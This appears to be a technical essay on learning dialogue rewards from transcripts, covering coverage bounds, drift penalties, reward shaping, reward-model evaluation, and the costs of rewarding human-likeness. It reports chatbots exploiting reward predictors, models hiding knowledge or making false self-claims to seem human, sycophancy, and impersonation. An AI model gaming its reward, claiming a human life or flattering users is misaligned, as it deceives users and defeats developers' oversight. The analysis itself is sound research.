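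The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average error is the sum of π|r̂ − r| over all replies, and each term equals (π/√π₀) × (√π₀|r̂ − r|). The squares of the first factor sum to C(π) and the squares of the second sum to ε², so the average error is at most √(C(π) × ε²), or ε√C(π).

A limit on regret follows. Let π* be the policy with the highest true reward and π̂ the one with the highest predicted reward. The predictor may underrate π* and overrate π̂, but only by the amounts above, and it rates π̂ at least as high as π*. Therefore

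regret ≤ √(C(π*)ε²) + √(C(π̂)ε²).

In the example, ε² is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. A policy that always gives the odd reply has C = 1/0.001 = 1,000, so the predictor's error is at most √(1,000 × 0.004) = 2, which equals the actual error. If the developer allows only policies that never give a reply more than twice as often as it occurs in the data, C is at most 2, and the regret compared with the best of those policies is at most 0.18.

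A low error therefore does guarantee a good policy when the data cover every reply that either policy gives often. If every possible reply has a probability of at least p in the data, C cannot exceed 1/p, and a sufficiently accurate predictor ensures low regret. This condition might be practical for an agent that chooses among 100 clusters of replies. It is infeasible for free text, because Persona-Chat's vocabulary of 19,667 words allows about 10⁸⁶ strings of 20 words, so some must have a probability below 10⁻⁸⁵.

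A better way of using the predictor cannot remove this problem. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there is a case where its regret relative to a policy with coverage C is at least a quarter of √(Cε²).

These are worst cases, and training may stop before it reaches them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy that stores a separate weight for each reply. Under policy-gradient training, a reply's weight grows at a rate equal to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the policy starts with the same probabilities as the data in the example, the weight for human replies, counted as one reply, grows about 500 times as fast as the weight for the odd reply. The policy would learn to give human replies long before the error mattered. But this protection weakens as training continues.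 A real chatbot also has no separate weight for each reply, so rewarding one reply makes similar ones more likely. The chatbots that learned to exploit their rewards found replies that were rare at the start.

### What a penalty for drift changes

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from the Pearson correlation ρ between predicted and true rewards on the data. Let G be the gain in average true reward when moving from π₀ to π, and Ĝ the gain in average predicted reward, each in standard deviations of that reward on the data. If ρ is positive and π gives only replies that occur in the data,

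G ≥ (1/ρ) [Ĝ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)],

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is C(π) − 1.

The proof rescales both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the data, then subtracts ρ times the true reward from the predicted one. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ² on the data. By Cauchy–Schwarz, its average can change by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²) when the replies come from π instead. Rearranging this bound gives the formula.

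The table applies it to the example, counting all human replies as one reply.

| Policy | Predicted gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a human reply | 1.00 | 1 | At least 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Always the odd reply | 1.00 | 999 | At least −1.00 | −1.00 |

The predicted reward alone cannot distinguish these two policies, but a developer who maximises the predicted gain minus the penalty √((1 − ρ²)χ²) will choose the human reply. A higher correlation ρ requires a smaller penalty.

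The usual penalty, the KL divergence, is more lenient towards rare replies. Suppose the predictor gives the odd reply 2 instead of 1. If the developer subtracts βK from the predicted reward, the best policy is proportional to π₀e^(r̂/β). With β = 0.1, it gives the odd reply 98% of the time. If the developer subtracts βχ²/2 instead, the best policy is

π = π₀ max{0, (r̂ − λ)/β},

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the same β, this policy gives the odd reply 1.2% of the time. A stronger KL penalty also works here, since β = 0.5 reduces the figure to 1.4%, but the developer has to know that it is needed.

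In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, training a language model without a penalty lowered its true reward, as measured by a larger reward model, from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and training with the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs, but the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of settings.

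Longer conversations make drift harder to control. If a policy doubles the original probability of every reply it gives, an eight-turn conversation becomes 2⁸ = 256 times as likely. A guarantee therefore requires comparing how often each policy reaches a given point in a conversation, as well as what it says there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising differences in single choices cannot give such a guarantee in general. In their simulation of insulin treatment, the best KL penalty on single choices left the true reward slightly below the original policy's, while the best χ² penalty on the situations reached and the choices made there raised it about a third of the way from the original policy's value to zero.

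The guarantee can prevent a policy from becoming worse than π₀, but it does not ensure that any improvement is possible. It also requires a value for ρ, which the developer can estimate only with true rewards for a sample of replies.

### Different rewards can produce the same policy

A predictor can also have a large error and still train the right policy, because different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case of a constant reward, every reply is equally good, so whatever people did in the transcripts was optimal. Methods that infer a reward from behaviour need a further assumption to rule out a constant reward.

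*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data leave several candidates. The ambiguity is harmless if all the candidates lead to the same result in the intended use. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) the policy that a developer would obtain from R. The data are sufficient if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

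Potential-based shaping is a harmless ambiguity. It turns a reward R₁ into

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The potential Φ assigns any number to each state, and 0 to the end of the conversation. When the rewards of a conversation are added up, with discounting, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the opening state. The policy cannot change the opening state, so it cannot gain anything from the shaping.

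In a two-turn conversation with γ = 1 and the +1/−1 rule, let Φ be 1 at the start, −2 after a real first reply and 2 after a random one. The reward is then 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 for a real first reply and −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 for a random one.

| First reply, second reply | Original rewards | Total | Shaped rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, real | 1, 1 | 2 | −2, 3 | 1 |
| Real, random | 1, −1 | 0 | −2, 1 | −1 |
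| Random, real | −1, 1 | 0 | 0, −1 | −1 |
| Random, random | −1, −1 | −2 | 0, −3 | −3 |

Shaping lowers every total by 1, so two real replies remain the best choice. But on the first turn alone, the shaped reward is higher for a random reply than for a real one, and across the eight replies in the table its correlation with the original reward is exactly 0. A test on single replies would therefore reject this reward even though it has the right optimal policy.

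Shaping can still affect how quickly an agent learns. An agent that ignores later turns would also choose wrongly here.

### Distances that allow for shaping

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores shaping and scale. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

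where A is a randomly drawn action and S and S′ are independently drawn states. The potentials cancel out, so a reward and its shaped version become identical. EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two converted rewards, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. The paper proves that the distance bounds the regret of optimal policies, and finds that a learned reward's distance from the true one predicts how well policies trained on it perform, even in new environments.

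EPIC draws the states independently, so in dialogue s might be the horror-film chat and S′ a conversation about a Honda Civic, although no reply leads from one to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

The result also depends on which replies the developer samples. The predictor at the start of this section has a Pearson distance of only 0.03 (a correlation of 0.998), because the odd reply is as rare in the sample as in the test data.

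*STARC* (2023) sets a stricter standard: a small distance between two reward functions must guarantee that the regret is a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies. It proves that distances built like EPIC do not meet this standard and defines a family of distances that do. These distances depend on which states each action can lead to, so computing them for a chatbot would require a model of how people respond to each reply.

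All these distances compare a learned reward with a reference. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers usually learn a reward because they don't know the true one. In open-ended dialogue, the synthetic label could be the reference, but the distance would then measure only how well the predictor had learned the labelling rule. The common alternative is to train a policy and have people judge its output. This is expensive, and the result depends on the training algorithm and its settings as well as on the reward.

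### Does test accuracy predict the trained policy?

Researchers usually test reward models trained on preferences by their accuracy, the share of test cases in which the model scores the better reply higher. Several groups have checked whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy, using another reward model as the true reward.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each one in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect predictors of it. For each of the 90 pairs, they measured how much of the achievable improvement a policy gained by using the predictor:

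(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

Here J is the average true reward, π₀ the original policy, π the policy optimised for the predictor, and π* a policy optimised for the true reward with the same settings. Accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with this share when the policy picked the best of several replies, and 0.64 after reinforcement learning. Even so, optimising for predictors with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

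These correlations may be higher than a developer should expect, because the ten models differed mainly in the amount of random label noise. Ordinary reward models also have systematic faults, such as a preference for long replies. When Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 existing reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

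Not counting every wrong ranking as an error improved the prediction somewhat. If the reward model ranks the worse of two replies higher, training will usually still make that reply rarer as long as its score is below the policy's current average. Some errors can even help. A policy often settles on a common, mediocre reply and takes a very long time to move on to a rare, excellent one, so underrating the mediocre reply can speed up learning.

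Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give the policy very little guidance, because it gives almost equal scores to all the replies the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores over the policy's own replies. If V is a thousandth as large, this minimum time is ten times as long.

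One experiment compared six reward models, including one built to be perfectly accurate but with low reward variance. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. A combination of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial model, and six models is a small sample. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, when an inaccurate reward can cause the true reward to level off or fall.

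Higher variance in reward scores helps only when it reflects real differences in quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good replies, and that training on these differences can produce bad policies. Grouping the scores into a few levels reduced reward hacking.

Some evidence does support accuracy tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark correlates highly with results in later use, both for picking the best of several replies and for reinforcement learning. But Shang and colleagues found similarly weak relationships when they measured accuracy on the same benchmark. The choice of reward models and policies probably explains part of the disagreement, since Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model for one language model was not the best for another.

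The design of the test also affects how well it predicts policy quality. Wen and colleagues found that tests with five replies per prompt predicted it better than tests with two. For reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs compare a very good reply with a middling one. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that pessimistic evaluation predicts later results better than average performance does. This is consistent with the example of the odd reply, where the only error that matters is hidden in the average.

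### What corrupted dialogues cover

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues' training and test data contain only real replies and randomly chosen human lines. The table shows what we could conclude from a low test error about several possible replies to the horror-film line.

| Reply | In the data? | What a low test error shows |
|---|---|---|
| The real reply | Yes | The predictor usually recognises it |
| A random human line | Yes, but each line is rare | The predictor is right about most such lines |
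| Another good reply, such as "which one?" | Only by chance, with a label of −1 | Nothing about its quality |
| A machine-written reply | No | Nothing |
| A good reply after a machine-written one | No | Nothing |

The generated data cover even human lines thinly, although half of B's replies are random human lines on average. If the program drew these evenly from the roughly 124,000 distinct lines in the training set, a particular line would follow a given context with a probability of about 0.000004. A policy that always gave this line would have a C of about 250,000. With ε² at 0.004, the limit on the predictor's error would be about 32, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 2. For a machine-written reply that never occurs in the data, C is infinite.

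The 2019 ensemble was safer because choosing the best of 100 attempts makes any outcome at most 100 times as likely, and all the candidates were lines from humans. But the predictor was tested on conversations whose random replies all came at the start, while the agents could make mistakes at any turn. The measured error may therefore not apply to the agents' conversations.

The guarantee based on correlation is also weak here because it only ensures improvement over the process that produced the data. That process replaces half of B's replies with random lines, so almost any working chatbot would do better. The guarantee covers only the synthetic labels, so it does not limit how much worse a policy can do on things people value that the labels miss.

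The labels also make the reward only partially identifiable. Each label is a total for the whole conversation, so it does not determine how the predictor divides that total among the replies. This is harmless if the agent is trained on totals. The ambiguity is more serious for replies outside the data. Two predictors could agree on every human and random reply, yet one could give all machine-written replies +1 and the other −1. Adding more corrupted dialogues would not show which is right. Either predictor would work for choosing between human lines, but if a chatbot writes its own replies, the two would train it in opposite directions.

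Low variance in the predicted rewards may also be a problem. A chatbot that already stays on topic writes few replies that look random, so a predictor that has learned mainly to reject random lines may give nearly all of the chatbot's replies the same high score. The chatbot would then learn slowly even if the predictor made no mistakes.

The direct remedy is to label replies written by the policy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained only on existing replies were 76% accurate on existing replies but 59% accurate on the policy's own. Models trained only on the policy's replies were 63% and 66% accurate, respectively. Models that did well on existing replies but badly on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking. A discriminator also trains on the policy's replies and needs no human labels, but it treats all of those replies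 as bad, including the good ones.

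## When sounding human is the wrong goal

If a reward predictor measured human-likeness perfectly, a chatbot trained on it would learn to talk like the people in the transcripts. Whether this is desirable depends on who those people were and what the chatbot is for.

### False claims that earn full reward

The crowd workers who wrote Persona-Chat for Zhang and colleagues were playing characters. Both speakers knew this, so a line like "i have two jobs" deceived nobody, even if it was untrue of the person typing. A chatbot that tells a user the same thing makes a false statement about itself, but the +1/−1 rule still gives it full reward.

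Cuayáhuitl and colleagues print the horror-film chat as their example of a well-rewarded dialogue, but most of Speaker B's replies describe a human life. Speaker B has two jobs, has read 20 books this year, works in the movies, does stunts, helps an only parent, takes after her and has grown fond of a hardware store. The only exception is "but a good movie is always good". A chatbot that gave all eight replies would earn the maximum reward of 8, though seven of them would be false.

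Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, measured how common such replies are. They drew about 100 replies from each of nine sources and asked US crowd workers whether a machine could truthfully say them. Answers differed little between workers who pictured a humanoid robot and those who pictured a chatbot on a phone. The table gives the approximate share of replies that the majority judged impossible.

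| Source | Impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| Sentences describing Persona-Chat characters | 50% |
| Replies by Blender, a chatbot trained partly on similar data | 33% |
| Chats between crowd workers playing characters over several sessions | 30% |
| Reddit | 20% |
| Chats based on Wikipedia articles | 14% |
| Empathetic listening, and persuading someone to donate | 10% |
| MultiWOZ, bookings and travel information | Almost none |

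Each reply had only about four raters, and fewer than half of the survey responses passed the quality checks, so small differences in the table mean little. The figure for Persona-Chat is high enough to matter despite these limits. If half of the sentences describing characters cannot be true of a machine, and the sentences are independent, a chatbot could truthfully adopt only one in 32 five-sentence characters.

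MultiWOZ does well because the person answering was doing a job that a machine can do. Gros and colleagues recommend telling people who supply a chatbot's side of a conversation to play the part of a machine. A chatbot could then imitate them without falsely claiming to have a job or a mother.

### Human faults and superhuman skill

People in transcripts also make mistakes, say dull things and insult each other, and the +1/−1 rule labels all of it as good. In the same survey, about 13% of Reddit replies made raters uncomfortable even when the raters imagined a person saying them.

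Rudeness can make a chatbot seem more human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the person in 23% of its rounds, about as often as they picked GPT-4o with minimal instructions. Many participants chose ELIZA because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

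A reply that is better than anything a person would write earns too little reward. Under the +1/−1 rule it can earn no more than an ordinary human reply, and a discriminator may give it much less. Suppose people give an exceptionally clear explanation once in 10,000 replies and a chatbot gives one once in every ten. A perfect discriminator would score such an explanation 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.1) = 0.001, so the chatbot could raise its reward by explaining things less well.

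Jones and Bergen found something similar. When they told GPT-4.5 only to convince people that it was human, it won 36% of rounds. It won 73% when they also told it to act like an introverted 19-year-old, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to have "expansive world knowledge". These instructions changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from hiding knowledge. But participants who identified the human by a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, which suggests that displaying too much knowledge does make a machine easier to identify.

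### What users prefer

People often prefer answers that they recognise as less human. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, showed 100 annotators pairs of answers to questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, one by a language model and one by a real user. The annotators judged the model's answer more human in only 6.7% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. They gave both judgements on the same screen, which may have influenced the results. The human answers may also have been mediocre, since the benchmark includes unpopular answers as well as popular ones.

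The same experiment gives some support to a human-like style. When the researchers rewrote the model's answers to cut excessive explanation, annotators judged the rewrites more human in 31.1% of comparisons and preferred them in 67.4%. The gain in preference is within the margin of error, but it shows that an answer can become more human-like without becoming less popular.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, studied tone in particular. Their measure, HumT, uses the language model GPT-2 to estimate whether a text s sounds more like the words of a person or of a thing:

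HumT(s) = log [(P("He said s") + P("She said s")) / P("It said s")].

HumT, the logarithm of a ratio, measures how human-like a text's tone is. "Hello!" gets a positive score and computer code a negative one. HumT scores cover more than 400,000 examples from five datasets of preferred and rejected replies. People chose the preferred replies in four datasets, and an AI model chose them in the fifth, UltraFeedback. In all five, the preferred replies had a less human-like tone on average. The largest difference, about 4% in that ratio, was in PRISM, which has many conversations about values and controversial topics. For greetings, the preferred replies were about 3% more human-like, but this difference was not statistically significant.

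These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tone. The replies came from many models, and a stronger model may answer better and also make less small talk. In one pair, the rejected reply gave the speaker's age as 30 and the preferred one identified the speaker as an AI. Whoever chose between them may have been objecting to the falsehood.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a model on 500 pairs in which the preferred reply was the less human-like one. People then compared its replies with the original model's on prompts where the new replies were clearly less human-like. They preferred the new model on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The training also taught the model other features of the preferred replies, so even this lead may not come from tone. The result suggests that a chatbot can lose some of its human-like tone without users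 liking it less, but it is weaker evidence that users dislike such a tone. Some participants found the original model friendlier and more engaging, while others found the new one less wordy or objected to an AI that pretended to care.

When asked directly, many people say they want more human-like AI. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food, and 76.2% said afterwards that they would prefer a more human-like system.

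A second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, varied the chatbot's design. The most human-like version had a name, varied its response speed, wrote informally and showed warmth. People wrote more to it than to the most machine-like version, although this may be partly because the chatbot also wrote more. They did not trust it with more points in a game with real stakes. Brazilian participants were more inclined to use a human-like version again, while Japanese participants were less inclined to reuse one with the human-like design but without the warmth. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so these national differences are tentative.

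These studies' findings conflict partly because "human-like" means different things in them. When participants explained what made GPT-4o seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their perspective and 23% its speed. HumT, by contrast, rises with warm words and the pronoun "I". A user could easily want a chatbot to follow a conversation as well as a person does and still be annoyed when it says it is sorry. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also told participants that they were talking to an AI and instructed the chatbot not to claim a body or emotions, so a chatbot can offer much of what people like about human-like conversation without making false claims.

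*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that 38 of 54 people mentioned naturalness when explaining which animated agent they liked best. Every agent was designed to look and sound human, so the study cannot show that people would choose a human-like agent over a plainer one. The paper also warns that people tend to trust human-like systems and forgive their mistakes, which could discourage them from checking medical answers.

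### Where passing for a person is the purpose

Human-likeness is the right goal for a simulated user. The developer knows that the speaker is a program, so a line like "i have two jobs" is part of the role. Typos, impatience and dull replies are useful too, because a chatbot tested only on polite, articulate users may fail with real ones. The simulators in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* and those of Gul and colleagues can therefore reasonably aim to be indistinguishable from people.

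An assistant's purpose is to help, and sounding human matters only where it makes the help easier to use. A companion chatbot is a harder case, since natural conversation is much of what it offers. But even Zhang and colleagues, who developed Echo-N1, reward empathy separately and want the model to be more empathetic than people, which a reward for resembling people cannot teach.

### Impersonation and deception

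A chatbot that learned from Persona-Chat might mislead users about what it is without anyone intending it, but someone could also use a convincing imitation to deceive people deliberately. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* warns that a model trained to write like a particular person is well suited to impersonation, and names fabricated messages, fraud and social engineering as risks. It recommends watermarks in generated text and better AI detectors. Detectors may offer limited protection, because anyone who can run one can also use its score as a training reward.

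*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could imitate one of the researchers to people who knew them. The system drew on ten years of the researcher's messages. A friend or colleague chatted with both the system and the researcher in each of 20 rounds, and picked the real one in 13. In ten other rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also pretending to be the researcher, and won seven.

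Neither result differs significantly from chance, but friends may still be able to tell the difference. With 13 correct answers in 20 rounds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The game also gives players a set topic to prevent questions that a suspicious friend would probably ask, such as what one of them gave the other for a birthday.

Such systems also raise a problem of consent. Wellyanto and colleagues report that when one commercial assistant gained access to personal message archives, the strongest public objection was that the other people in the conversations had never agreed to it. Any reward learned from private transcripts has the same problem, because each transcript contains at least two people's words.

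Jones and Bergen worry about what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "counterfeit people". They suggest that these imitations could give whoever controls them influence over users' opinions and make real conversation less valuable. Experience may not protect people, since participants who frequently used chatbots were no better at identifying them. Participants did better when they said something strange to see how the other side reacted, but few tried it.

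### Human-likeness as one term among several

A developer can combine a reward for human-likeness with rewards for correctness, safety or helpfulness. The result then depends on how the developer combines them.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it likes horror films. The false reply "yes, i saw one last night" scores 0.9 for human-likeness and 0 for truth. The true reply "I can't watch films, but I can suggest one" scores 0.4 for human-likeness and 1 for truth. If truth has weight w and human-likeness has weight 1 − w, the false reply gets a total of 0.9(1 − w) and the true one gets 0.4(1 − w) + w. The false reply scores higher whenever w is below one third.

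Multiplying the terms, as VARL does with correctness, prevents this trade because a false reply then gets no reward, but it doesn't improve the remaining replies. In the earlier horror-film example, people say "which one?" 50% of the time, "i'd rather read" 40% and "i don't know" 10%. If a truth check rejects "i'd rather read", a discriminator rewards the other two replies equally when the chatbot says "which one?" 83% of the time and the dull "i don't know" 17%, up from 10%.

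The check can also be wrong. Gros and colleagues trained classifiers to detect replies that a machine could not truthfully give. One of the best caught 84% of them, but raters thought a machine could truthfully have given 59% of the replies it flagged. Used as a penalty, this classifier would have discouraged many harmless replies. Part of the error comes from disagreement among the raters, and newer models would probably do better.

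Transcripts cannot supply the weights, because "i have two jobs" and "but a good movie is always good" are both labelled +1. Developers can try several weights, but they then need another measure to decide which result is best. Users' choices are an obvious candidate, but weights fitted to them would favour flattery. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic AI system, a neutral one and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic system, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

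When a task has a checkable outcome, developers can choose the reward weights that lead to the most successes. In open-ended chat, they have to decide what the chatbot is for. For an assistant, it seems better to require every reply to be truthful about the assistant itself than to make truthfulness one term in the reward, which charm could outweigh. The right amount of warmth may differ between a greeting and a political question, or between users in Brazil and Japan. To find out, developers would need to ask people to judge replies, and learning from transcripts was supposed to avoid that work.
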